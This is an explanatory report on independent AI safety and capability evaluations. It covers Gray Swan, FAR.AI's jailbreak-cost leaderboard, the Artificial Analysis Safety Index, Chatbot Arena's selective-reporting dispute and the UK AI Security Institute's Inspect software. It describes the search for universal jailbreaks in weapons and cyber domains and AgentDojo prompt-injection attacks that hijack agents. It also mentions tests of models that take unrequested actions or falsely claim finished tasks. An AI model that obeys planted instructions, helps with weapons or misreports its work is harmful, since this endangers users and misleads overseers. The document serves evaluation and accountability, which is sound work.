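Even a model that rarely gives harmful help in a single attempt may give it to someone who keeps trying. Gray Swan puts the chance that a single attempt gets help with chemical weapons at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent and each had probability *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be *1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*. An attacker would then have a 50% chance of at least one success after about 50 attempts on Astra or 12 on Neon. Real attempts aren't independent, because people learn from their failures and companies can close suspicious accounts.

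### What it costs to defeat a safeguard

FAR.AI reports its results as a dollar cost, which takes repeated attempts into account. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) looked for "universal jailbreaks", reusable attacks that work on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. AI models drafted most of the 360 requests, and outside specialists reviewed half of the set.

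The team tried 1,000 attacks that software had put together at random and 500 that an experienced tester had chosen.

| Model | Random attacks that were universal (of 1,000) | Chosen attacks that were universal (of 500) | Average cost to find one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

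About one random attack in 16 worked on Grok and one in 56 on Gemini. Attacks succeeded about three and a half times as often on Grok, but Gemini's cost in dollars was nearly five times Grok's. The cost must also reflect other things, such as the price of each attempt and how many of the successful attacks were near-duplicates. Timm and colleagues report that other ways of calculating the cost change the amounts but not the ranking of the models.

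For Claude and GPT, the figure is a statistical minimum. Even when 1,000 random attacks all fail, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.3%. FAR.AI, which calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health", used only fixed attacks. It left out more expensive attacks that adjust to a model's replies and can work better against well-defended models.

The automated judges are another source of error, which readers can estimate only because FAR.AI published the error rates. The judges agreed with human testers on 89% of 600 sampled answers and rarely raised false alarms, but they missed 23.6% of the successful attacks in the sample. If they missed that share for every attack, one that worked on 95% of requests would appear to work on only 73% and would fall below the 75% threshold. The misses can't have been spread that evenly, because the judges missed a third of the successes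 in biology and the team still counted ten universal biological attacks on the older Grok 4.3. Even so, the counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low, and the zeros for Claude and GPT are a little less certain than they appear.

### Refusing harm without refusing everything

A model that refused every request would get a perfect result on both FAR.AI's test and the partly hidden AILuminate benchmark. Artificial Analysis tries to prevent this in its Safety Index by also measuring how often a model answers harmless requests on similar subjects. The score is a weighted average of that rate and the rate at which the model refuses harmful requests, with more weight on the refusal rate.

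The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. It leaves out bias and manipulation, where the right answer is a matter of judgement, and privacy, where it depends on context. These omissions make the scores easier to defend, but a buyer can't use them to check whether a hiring tool is biased.

Artificial Analysis tests commercial models through their developers' own services, including any filters, but runs open-weight models itself without adding a filter. Testing open-weight models this way is realistic for misuse, since a criminal who downloads a model won't install a filter. It is less useful to a hospital choosing between a commercial service and an open-weight model that it would run behind a filter.

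Four of the five tests come from public benchmarks, so outsiders can study the original questions and developers can train on them. Artificial Analysis adds "AA" to each benchmark's name, which suggests it adapted them. If so, anyone who wants to reproduce a score would need the adapted versions.

### Who pays the evaluators

Gray Swan depends on the industry it tests. In *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab*, Link (2026) announced that the company had raised $40 million from investors, named Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as users of its platform, and counted more than 20 customers. Gray Swan's sales page, *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, offers developers findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card". Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, also sits on OpenAI's board, according to PulseAugur's *Gray Swan tackles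 AI security risks with advanced red teaming tools*.

Many of the attacks Gray Swan uses come from its Arena, a public contest in which people try to make models break their rules. Kahn (2026) reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and the developer Reflection AI had sponsored $300,000 in prizes for one competition. Gray Swan also runs private contests for developers, in which participants sign non-disclosure agreements.

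Gray Swan says that it pays for its public evaluations itself and follows a written conflict-of-interest policy. The results don't show simple favouritism towards customers either. OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places in the cheating test, but Google DeepMind, which has also used Gray Swan to test models before release, came last. Customers could still gain an indirect advantage, because a developer that buys private tests from Gray Swan learns what kinds of failure it looks for and can train against them without seeing the public tracker's questions. That training might make the model safer in general, or only better at Gray Swan's sort of test.

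Gray Swan has a reason to make models look unsafe, too, because it sells software that protects businesses from them. The day after the launch, it added results for a version of Nemotron labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", which it had apparently hardened itself. If so, Gray Swan is scoring its own product on a private test, the practice that independent evaluation is supposed to replace. It is also developing 12 more benchmarks with Nvidia, Nemotron's maker.

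FAR.AI has less to sell, but it had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic, the two developers that did best on its leaderboard. In *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025), it reported finding serious weaknesses in the safeguards of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 and helping the companies reduce them. The repairs were useful and may partly explain why the companies' later models held up. The work may also have given the two companies more experience of FAR.AI's methods than some rivals had.

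Artificial Analysis let "industry partners" identify the harms of most concern. Nvidia and Microsoft, which both make AI models, helped develop the list of risks that it published with the index, and Gray Swan was among the supporters. The harms chosen for the first version are serious by any standard, so the partners probably did little damage. Their influence could matter more when the index expands into areas where companies disagree about what a model should do.

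*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) notes that the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independence also covers results-dependent payment and recusal (keeping people with a conflict of interest out of a decision). Recusal would be the obvious remedy for Kolter's tie to OpenAI. A reader has more reason to trust the ranking if Gray Swan can show that he had no part in testing OpenAI's models.

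### What private questions protect

Gray Swan keeps its questions private so that they "stay out of training data". This is a good reason, given what happened to SWE-bench Verified, and publishing questions about chemical and biological weapons could also help an attacker. But the public can't look for mistakes in private questions, as outsiders did with WMDP and SWE-bench Verified. If Gray Swan's scenarios have similar faults, its own staff and the outside experts it hires will have to find them.

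Several measures would reduce the need for trust:

- Gray Swan could publish old cheating scenarios when it replaces them, since most would pose little danger.
- Evaluators could follow FAR.AI in publishing how often their judges are wrong.
- Auditors like those that Brundage and colleagues propose for AI companies could inspect evaluators' private questions as well.
- Evaluators with different private questions can check each other. FAR.AI and Gray Swan both found OpenAI's models harder to misuse than Google's, though they tested different versions and both had worked with OpenAI.

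Developers also need a way to dispute results. FAR.AI privately gave the affected companies full records of their models' failures so they could verify the failures and fix the weaknesses. Its launch announcement included no response from Google or Grok's maker. Gray Swan has a page for reporting errors and keeps a public log of changes. A developer can't easily challenge an error in a question it hasn't seen, but showing it the question makes that question less useful for the next test. The fairest arrangement is probably to show the developer the answers that failed, replace the corresponding questions afterwards, and print any reply beside the score. The developer should not be able to veto or delay publication.

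### A simulation of public and private tests

Private questions are useful only if the resulting scores are informative about the models people will use. Dave's team, from Stanford University and the University of British Columbia, explored this by simulating an AI market with six developers, an evaluator, a regulator, the media, four kinds of funder and 51 groups of consumers. Over 40 monthly rounds, developers divide their budgets between research, safety and product work, the evaluator publishes scores, and the others react. In some runs, language models make the organisations' decisions. In others, the organisations follow fixed rules, as consumers always do.

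Every simulated AI model has a level of ability in reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and agentic work. A benchmark score is a weighted sum of these six abilities plus some random noise. Consumers' satisfaction is also a weighted sum, but its weights reflect what they need. The researchers measure the gap:

*gap = benchmark score − satisfaction of the consumers whose needs best match the benchmark*

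A positive gap means that the benchmark score overstates what users get. Developers can't see the exact weights, but they learn which investments raise their scores. The simulated benchmarks give too much weight to reasoning and coding, so developers who pursue scores neglect other things consumers want.

Dave and colleagues compared public benchmarks with ones that keep their questions and weights private. Privacy narrowed the gap on most benchmarks but widened it on a few, depending on which abilities earned more credit in the private version. In a simplified example with two abilities, a model scores 90 in coding and 50 in communication, and its users value both equally, so their satisfaction is 70.

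| Version of the test | Weight on coding | Weight on communication | Score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 70% | 30% | 78 | 8 |
| Private, closer to users' needs | 60% | 40% | 74 | 4 |
| Private, further from users' needs | 80% | 20% | 82 | 12 |

Nobody has trained a model on the questions in either private version, yet one of them is more misleading than the public test. Outsiders who can't see the questions would have trouble telling the two private versions apart.

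The researchers call the simulation a "hypothesis generator" because their own assumptions partly determine the result. They set consumers' needs by hand, made scores a simple weighted sum and decided how the private weights would differ from the public ones. They also did too few runs with language models to draw firm statistical conclusions from them, and researchers have not agreed on how to validate simulations of this kind. The result shows that private questions could make a benchmark more misleading, but not how often they do in practice.

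It also applies more directly to tests of usefulness than to tests of misuse. A person who wants help with a chemical weapon may be very satisfied with a model that provides it, and the people at risk may never have used the model. The simulation generates harmful incidents, but its measure of the gap excludes them.

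## Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard built from public votes

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where anyone can put a question to two anonymous AI models and vote for the better answer. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started it in 2023. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that visitors had compared answers more than 10 million times by June 2026. Unlike Gray Swan, Arena has no fixed list of questions to keep secret, because visitors keep writing new ones.

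The votes measure what people prefer, not whether a model is safe. Someone who asks for a letter to trick a pensioner out of her bank details will presumably vote for the model that writes it. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) acknowledged in *Chatbot Arena*, their paper on how the site works, that they had overlooked safety. Arena still matters for public oversight because it is the most prominent evaluation resource that the public produces.

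### From votes to ratings

A visitor types a question, and the site chooses two models and shows their answers, labelled "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can ask follow-up questions before picking a winner, declaring a tie or rejecting both answers. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so their reputations can't sway it.

A model that faced only weak opponents would win most of its votes, so a simple winning percentage would be misleading. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for ranking competitors by paired comparisons. Each AI model has a strength, *ξ*, and the chance that A beats B depends on the difference between their strengths:

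*P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(ξB − ξA))*

Software finds the model strengths that best fit all the votes. Suppose model A wins 75% of its votes against model B, which is odds of 3 to 1, and B wins 60% against model C, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. Under the formula these odds multiply, so A should beat C at 4.5 to 1, or 82% of the time, even if no one has compared the two directly. The leaderboard converts strengths into points, with a 400-point lead meaning odds of 10 to 1, so A would be about 191 points ahead of B. A model with a 17-point lead would win only about 52% of votes.

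### How reliable the votes are

To check the votes, Chiang's team asked Berkeley graduate students to judge a sample of comparisons between GPT-4-Turbo and two weaker models. The students didn't know which model had written which answer, and they looked up the facts. The public agreed with each student 73% to 83% of the time.

Much of this agreement could be chance, because everyone usually preferred GPT-4-Turbo. Against Llama 2, the public chose it 81% of the time and one student chose it 89% of the time. Two people voting at those rates for unrelated reasons would agree about 75% of the time, and the public and this student agreed 73% of the time. The calculation is rough because of ties. Agreement was higher relative to chance for the other weak model, GPT-3.5. The public picked the better model overall, but a single vote is weak evidence that one answer was better than another.

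Surge AI, a company that sells human-labelled data, disagreed with 52% of the 500 votes it reviewed. It argues that visitors favour answers that look impressive over correct ones. Surge has a commercial interest in the subject, but Chiang and colleagues also found that visitors overlooked factual errors.

People could also cheat by working out which model is which and voting for a favourite. Chiang's team tested a method for spotting unusual voters on 25 people who had entered nonsense or repeated themselves and 25 ordinary users. At its stricter setting, it caught 13 of the first group and wrongly flagged one of the second. Someone paid to promote a model would probably be harder to catch than someone who keeps typing the same thing.

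Despite these weaknesses, other researchers have copied the method for programming, scientific questions and, in *DSArena* (2026), data analysis.

### Private tests and selective reporting

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, April 2025) is the most detailed criticism of Arena. It combines records of 2 million votes, covering 243 models from 42 developers. Many of its authors worked at Cohere, an AI company with models on the leaderboard, and they began investigating after noticing that one of their models appeared less often than its rivals.

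They found that some developers were testing several unreleased versions of a model under false names, seeing the scores privately and publishing only the best one, which is selective reporting. To count the hidden versions, the team collected 5,800 comparisons from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed 27 hidden versions to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, 10 to Google and none to academic laboratories. These counts are approximate because a model can name the wrong maker.

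Selective reporting would raise scores even if all the versions were equally good. Each measured score is the true score plus random error, because Arena collects a limited number of votes. If the errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*, the highest of ten scores will be on average 1.54*σ* above the true score. For a model that wins about half its votes, with no ties, *σ* is roughly 347 points divided by the square root of the number of votes. The table applies this to versions with identical true scores.

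| Versions tested | Expected boost in *σ* | Points, with 1,000 votes each | Points, with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 |

A difference of 17 points can change a model's rank on a crowded leaderboard. When Cohere secretly entered two identical copies of a small model, they scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Cohere also entered two different versions of a larger model, both of which it had considered good enough to release. They scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

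Singh and colleagues also simulated the effect and got much larger boosts, but their paper reports the size inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another.

### Unequal shares of the data

Developers receive, and can train on, the questions visitors ask their models. Singh's team estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of Arena's data and Google 19.2%. The developers of 83 open-weight models had together received 29.7%, and those of 41 models released with more than their weights had received 8.9%.

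Some developers got more data because they tested more private versions, and some because Arena showed their models more often. In the sample, a single Google or OpenAI model appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while a model from the start-up Reka appeared in at most 3.3%. Developers that ran their own models received every question users sent to those models. Developers whose models ran on another company's computers often had to rely on public data or ask Arena for a 20% sample.

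Arena also stopped showing many models. Singh and colleagues counted 205 that had nearly or completely disappeared from voting, though Arena listed only 47 as retired. This affected 80% of proprietary models and 88% to 89% of the others. Removing models can distort the ratings because the Bradley-Terry model assumes that conditions stay the same, but Arena's visitors change what they ask over time. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, removing one model halfway through changed the final ranking.

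To test whether Arena data helps a developer, the team trained three copies of a small Cohere model, varying the share of Arena data but not the amount of training. They then used GPT-4o as an automated judge to compare the copies with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena's visitors.

| Arena data in training | Wins against Llama on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
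| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, fell slightly. Singh and colleagues concluded that the training had helped with Arena-style questions but not more generally. MMLU is a poor test of general improvement, because a model can get better at conversation without learning more academic facts.

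Fresh questions only partly protect Arena from leaked answers, because some questions repeat. In Cohere's records, 7.3% of the questions from December 2024 came up again word for word in January. A developer with last month's questions therefore already has a small share of this month's.

### The operators' reply

The operators, then called LMArena, disputed most of the criticisms in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*.

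| Criticism | Reply |
|---|---|
| Private testing can add 100 points | The simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. The real boost is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and new votes remove it |
| Identical copies got different scores | The difference was within the margin of error |
| Large companies got special treatment | Any developer may test as many versions as Arena has capacity for, and Cohere had tested nine since January |
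| The testing policy was unstated | Rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 |
| Open-source models got only 8.8% of the data | Open models, including open-weight ones, made up 40.9% |
| Arena data can more than double performance | The experiment used ArenaHard and an automated judge, not Arena's voters |
| Large companies' models appeared too often | Arena shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve the user experience |

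LMArena is about right on the size of the boost from luck, since its figure of 11 points is close to the 14 that the calculation above gives for 50 identical versions with 3,000 votes each. New votes also shrink the boost, but gradually. If old and new votes count equally, a model that got a boost in its first 3,000 votes needs another 3,000 to halve it, and by then the press may have reported its launch-day rank.

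Real differences between versions can have a larger effect. *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators' technical note on the simulation, argues that helping developers find their best version is part of a benchmark's job. That would be a good answer if the version voters liked best were also the most useful. According to Surge, Meta tuned a version of Llama 4 Maverick for the leaderboard, and it answered "what time is it?" with bullet points, bold text and emojis. A developer that tries 27 versions has more chances to find one that suits Arena's voters than a developer that tries one, and the leaderboard didn't show how many versions each developer had tried.

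Some of the other disagreements are smaller than they look. The critics' figures for open-weight and open-source models add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's 40.9%. The rules on unreleased models were public, but LMArena promised to "explicitly state" that everyone could test several versions, which suggests that the rules had not made this clear. Cohere's nine tests show that a company could get access if it asked, but not that university researchers knew they could ask.

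Singh's team points out that ArenaHard scores have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's rankings. But a model trained on Arena data might do better with an automated judge than with people, so the doubling in the training experiment may not carry over to real votes.

### What Arena changed

LMArena first promised to mark a model's score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes, but only if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. Under the current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a score based on votes from before the release is preliminary however many models the developer tested, but Arena no longer says how many new votes are enough.

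Arena also publishes a list of retired models. To have a score appear before a model's full public release, a developer must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if the released version differs. This should prevent a developer from topping the leaderboard with a special version that the public never gets. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (April 2026) already included these rules.

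Singh and colleagues also asked Arena to publish every private score and to set a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time. Arena has done neither. Developers can still test several versions, receive the results privately and withdraw the ones that do badly. If Arena published just the number of versions behind each score, readers could estimate how much luck had contributed.

### From university project to company

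Before the project became a company, its sponsors included Google, Microsoft and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to Chiang and colleagues. The company dates from April 2025, according to the research firm Sacra, and raised $100 million the next month from investors led by Andreessen Horowitz and UC Investments, which manages the University of California's money. In January 2026 it raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026). In October it raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

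Some of the company's money comes from the developers on its leaderboard. In September 2025 it began selling AI developers and other businesses detailed analyses of model performance, based on its visitors' feedback. Constantin reported that annualised revenue had reached $100 million by June 2026, though customers pay for what they use and have not committed to recurring payments.

Arena therefore has the same kind of conflict of interest as Gray Swan, which also sells services to developers it ranks. Public voting offers some protection, since Arena can't simply decide that a customer's model wins. But Arena decides which models appear and how often, when to retire them, and how to turn votes into ratings. Favouritism in any of these decisions would be harder to notice than a changed vote.

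Arena has also started to measure behaviour more closely related to safety. Its Alignment Index, released in October 2026, tests whether models take actions that users didn't request, attribute statements to the wrong source or falsely claim to have finished a task. *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reported that several OpenAI models were near the top of the first ranking, with Claude Opus 5.5 sixth and Claude Fable ninth. OpenAI's models also did best in Gray Swan's test of cheating, which covers some similar behaviour.

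### The released conversations

Arena has published some of its visitors' conversations for research. An early collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, contains a million conversations but no votes. A later one has 100,000 conversations with votes, and researchers can also get about 1.9 million vote records without the conversation text.

These collections show who uses the site and what for. Chiang's team sorted the questions into 600 topics, the largest of which held only 1% of them. Singh and colleagues found that the share of questions in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. They also cite a count of one collection of 33,000 conversations, which had dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer, so a high rating may be weak evidence of how well a model would serve a literature student. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026)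 used Arena to study whether people's standards rise over time. Arena suits this question because the public keeps judging some models that haven't changed.

The published data were much less useful for checking Arena itself. Arena had left out comparisons involving private versions, so Singh's team had to collect its own from the live site. Arena had also removed repeated questions. The team could measure the repetition only because Cohere had kept its own records, which an outsider without a model on the leaderboard would not have had.

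Publishing conversations also raises privacy problems. Visitors must accept terms that allow publication, but many people accept terms without reading them, and a visitor can't consent on behalf of a colleague or relative whose problems they describe. Arena uses automated tools to remove personal and sensitive data before sharing conversations. Such tools are good at finding phone numbers but can miss a story that identifies someone without naming them. As with LAION-5B, nobody can recall copies people have already downloaded. Cleaning the published version also doesn't change the copy that a developer received when its model processed the question.

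The risk may grow as visitors bring Arena more of their work. Arena reports that its newer Agent Mode, in which models do work such as analysing files and fixing code, handled 160,480 tasks in one recent week. Outsiders don't need the text of conversations to recalculate the ratings, so Arena could publish the complete vote records, including those for private versions of models, and be much more selective about which conversations it releases.

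## Inspect, a government's open-source testing software

Inspect is free software for testing AI models. The UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI, released it in May 2024 and was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Inspect's users can run whatever tests they like on any model they can access, whereas Arena's visitors depend on its staff to choose the models. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024), Inspect was the first such platform that a state-backed body had released for wider use.

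With Inspect, the university group would not have needed to write its own program for its ten harmful requests. Inspect can connect to more than 20 model providers and run open-weight models on the group's own computers. It doesn't include access to unreleased models or cover the cost of requests.

### How one question becomes a score

The UK AI Security Institute's *Tutorial* includes a small test of whether a model gives sound advice on computer security. One of its questions is "What attributes should I set on cookies for strong security?" Cookies are small pieces of data that a website stores in a visitor's browser, and the right settings make them harder to steal or misuse. Inspect handles the question in four steps:

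1. **Dataset:** this holds the question and a target answer, "secure samesite and httponly".
2. **Solver:** this part of the program gets an answer from the model. Here it tells the model to act as a security expert and reply in a few words, then sends the question.
3. **Scorer:** this compares the reply with the target. A model might list the three settings in a different order, which a strict text comparison would mark wrong, so this test uses an automated judge.
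4. **Log:** this file records the question, the reply, the target and the verdict.

The model under test grades its own answers unless the tester chooses another judge. This is convenient but risky, because a weak model may also be a weak grader, and when two models are compared, each is scored by a different judge. The tutorial's example avoids the problem by having a Google model grade an OpenAI model.

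Tests of agents have the same parts but a more elaborate solver. In one example, the model has to find a hidden piece of text, or "flag", on a computer. It can run commands, submit up to three answers and exchange up to 30 messages. The commands run in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep the model from affecting anything outside. The scorer only checks whether the submitted answer contains the flag, so it needs no judge.

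An agent may fail a test because the model lacked the skill or because one of its tools was broken, and the score alone doesn't show which. The institute therefore increasingly reads the full records of what agents did as well as counting their successes, as it explained in *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*.

### The shared collection and its users

Later in 2024 the institute launched Inspect Evals, a collection of ready-made tests, with the London organisation Arcadia Impact and Canada's Vector Institute. Allaire complained in *Announcing Inspect Evals* that organisations had been writing their own versions of the same benchmarks, which duplicated work and left the code without outside review. The collection includes SWE-bench and tests of hacking skills, general knowledge and resistance to misuse.

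Inspect Evals had more than 70 evaluations by mid-2025 and is now usually described as having over 200. The larger figure counts tasks, and one evaluation can contain several, so the growth is smaller than it looks. Inspect Evals' *About the Register* lists more than 120 evaluations and more than 200 tasks for May 2026.

By then the collection had become hard to maintain. Different tests needed conflicting versions of the same supporting software, and thorough checks on every submission discouraged contributors. On 8 May 2026 the maintainers stopped accepting code for new tests. Authors now keep the code in their own repositories and submit a short file that points to a fixed version of it, so an update to one test can no longer break another. But most quality checks no longer block a listing. The four basic requirements are technical, such as fixing the versions of any outside files, and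 don't cover whether a test measures what its author claims, so users have to judge that themselves.

The institute published more of its methods on 18 June 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* describes a guide to everything a serious testing operation needs besides the tests, with links to open-source code where it exists. The guide has five parts:

| Part | What it covers |
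|---|---|
| Evaluate | Writing tests that others can repeat and that work across different companies' models |
| Isolate | Running a model's code safely, with stronger containment for riskier work |
| Connect | Managing requests to AI companies, including costs and records |
| Run | The computers, data and software that researchers work with |
| Scale | Using supercomputers to run the largest open-weight models |

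Two of the best-known independent evaluators rely on Inspect. Apollo Research replaced its own testing software with Inspect after a three-month trial, and METR built its testing platform on it. Other governments also use Inspect, and more than 240 people have contributed code. pepy.tech's *inspect-ai* (2026) counts 115.5 million downloads, but this figure is a poor measure of the number of users because it includes automated installations, which can happen thousands of times a day.

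The institute and its American counterpart developed stronger attacks for AgentDojo, a test of whether attackers can hijack an AI agent, but have not made them public. People outside the government who use the same software therefore can't repeat all of its tests.

### What the maintainers learned

*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025), written by three of the collection's maintainers, describes their first eight months. Volunteers did much of the work in five-week programmes, in which one manager oversaw five to ten engineers. Each volunteer first wrote a plan for converting a published benchmark to Inspect, including how to check the result. The volunteers then wrote the code and checked each other's versions in pairs. The institute paid for the collection's development, and the funder Open Philanthropy paid for coordinating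 the volunteers.

The volunteers checked a converted test mainly by running a leading model on it and seeing whether its score came within 5% of the published one. Mismatches were fairly common, because papers often left out details such as the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. Without these details, the volunteers could not easily tell whether they had made a mistake or were running a slightly different test.

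Cost was another problem. Volunteers were supposed to run the whole test where possible, but they often ran only a random sample, limited to $100 or to 10–20% of the questions. Such small samples make the 5% rule unreliable. Suppose a model's published score is 50% and a volunteer checks a perfectly converted version on 100 random questions. If the rule means five percentage points, the new score will differ by more than that about 27% of the time, by chance alone. If a faulty conversion raised the model's true score to 60%, it would still pass about 18% of the time. The rule catches large errors, but a pass is weak evidence that the conversion is accurate.

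Some listed tests clearly miss their target. AgentDojo gives an agent ordinary jobs, such as paying a bill, and plants an attacker's instructions in the material it reads. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo* reports these results:

| Model | Successful attacks, original leaderboard | Successful attacks, Inspect version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.3% | 8.5% |
| GPT-4o | 47.7% | 31.4% |

The gap for GPT-4o is more than ten times the margin of 1.5 points given for the Inspect result. The maintainers list several differences between the versions, such as how the software handles the agent's use of tools, but they do not explain the gap. They do publish both figures, so readers can see that an Inspect score should not be compared with one from the original leaderboard. More generally, *Every Eval Ever* (2026) reports that different testing programs give different scores for nominally the same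 evaluation.

### Whether one model really did better

A model may also answer the same question differently each time. Abbas and colleagues use a formula from Evan Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, to decide how often to repeat each question:

*E[σᵢ²] / K ≪ Var(x̄)*

Here *E[σᵢ²]* is the average variance between repeated answers to the same question, *K* is the number of repeats, *Var(x̄)* is the variance of the average scores across questions, and ≪ means "much smaller than". To estimate the two variances, they run 100 random questions ten times each. If *E[σᵢ²]* is 0.06 and *Var(x̄)* is 0.18, a single run adds a third as much variance as the differences between questions. Six runs reduce that to an eighteenth. Further repeats achieve little, so the tester would do better to spend the money on more questions.

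Comparing two models raises the further question of whether the gap between their scores could be luck. Suppose Model A and Model B each answer the same 400 questions, with these results:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 240 | 40 |
| **A wrong** | 20 | 100 |

A scores 70% and B scores 65%. The simplest method treats the two scores as unrelated. Each has a standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves it: 2.29 points for A and 2.38 for B. The standard error of the difference is

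*√(2.29² + 2.38²) = 3.3 points*

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the five-point difference, from −1.5 to 11.5. Since the interval includes zero, the models might be equally good.

A paired comparison uses the fact that both models answered the same questions. It gives each question a difference, *d*, which is 1 if only A was right, −1 if only B was right, and 0 if they did equally well. The average of *d* is (40 − 20) ÷ 400, or five points again. Its standard deviation is 38.4 points, so the standard error is

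*38.4 / √400 = 1.9 points*

The interval now runs from 1.2 to 8.8 and excludes zero, so A is probably better. The paired method is more precise because it removes the variation caused by some questions being harder for both models.

This method requires each model's result on each question, which most leaderboards don't publish. Without those results, small gaps between models are hard to interpret. On a 500-task test such as SWE-bench Verified, the unpaired margin of error for the difference between two models scoring about 80% is roughly five points either way, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 were 0.8 points apart.

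Comparisons over time can also mislead because the test itself can change. In February 2026 the maintainers raised the time limit on MLE-Bench, a test of machine-learning skills, to six minutes. A newer model that scored higher after the change might have done so only because of the extra time. Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning* gives each test a version number that goes up whenever a change could affect scores. If two results come from different versions, Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* recommends rerunning the old model on the new version or the new model on the old one. Both cost money, and the first is impossible if the company has withdrawn the old model.

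### Rebuilding past results

Rerunning an evaluation can show how a model performs now, but it can't confirm how somebody obtained an earlier result. In *What Does an Evaluation License?*, Qin and Tong (2026) of Wuhan University examined whether outsiders could reconstruct published results from the evidence available. They searched the code, linked paper, documentation and linked data for each of 124 evaluations in a fixed copy of Inspect Evals. Only 14 had enough evidence to reconstruct a published claim.

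| First thing missing | Evaluations |
|---|---|
| Source files or results that the researchers could tie to a fixed version | 47 |
| Saved results for different models on the same questions | 35 |
| The automated judge's decisions | 9 |
| Something else, such as a rule for handling unfinished runs | 12 |
| Various items, in a random sample of ten that the researchers handled separately | 7 |

The missing files are often small. MMIU, a test of how well models understand several images together, has a public dataset of about 25.5 gigabytes. It does not include the models' answers to the multiple-choice questions, which would take up very little space. In another case, a Gemini model stopped after 42 of 78 hacking tasks. Counting the other 36 as failures would be unfair, and ignoring them would change the test, so the researchers could not calculate a comparable score.

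Even with enough evidence, which model ranks higher can depend on the scoring rule. In one evaluation of two Claude models on 34 office tasks, Haiku 4.5 made more progress on average (36% against 22%), but Sonnet 4 finished five tasks and Haiku 4.5 finished four. A difference of one task could easily be luck, but Qin and Tong treat that as a separate question from the choice of scoring rule.

They also examined AgentDojo, using the original project's records of attacks on three models. They calculated the percentage of successful attacks (lower is better) in several ways, three of which appear below.

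| How to count | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 1.1 | 20.8 | 27.2 |
| Only runs in which the agent also completed the user's task | 1.3 | 32.0 | 19.7 |
| Only the group of tasks with the worst result | 3.8 | 66.7 | 57.1 |

Claude comes first every time, but Gemini and GPT-4o-mini swap places when the rule changes. The models' behaviour is identical throughout.

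This doesn't show that the published ranking was wrong. Qin and Tong proposed the second and third rules and classed both as disputed. The second seems a poor measure of security because it ignores every successful attack that also spoiled the user's task. A person whose agent sends money to a thief has lost it whether or not the agent also paid the bill. One could reply that attacks are harder to notice when the user's task goes well. With the individual results, readers can choose the rule that suits their purpose and check whether the ranking changes.

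The census covers one copy of one collection, so the proportion of 110 in 124 may not hold for AI evaluations in general or for the tests registered since. It leaves out AgentDojo because the researchers had already audited it. They searched only public material linked to each evaluation and acknowledge that they may have missed something. Failure to reconstruct a result doesn't mean that the result is false or the test is faulty. Many of these tests are mainly meant to be run on new models, and outsiders can still use them for that.

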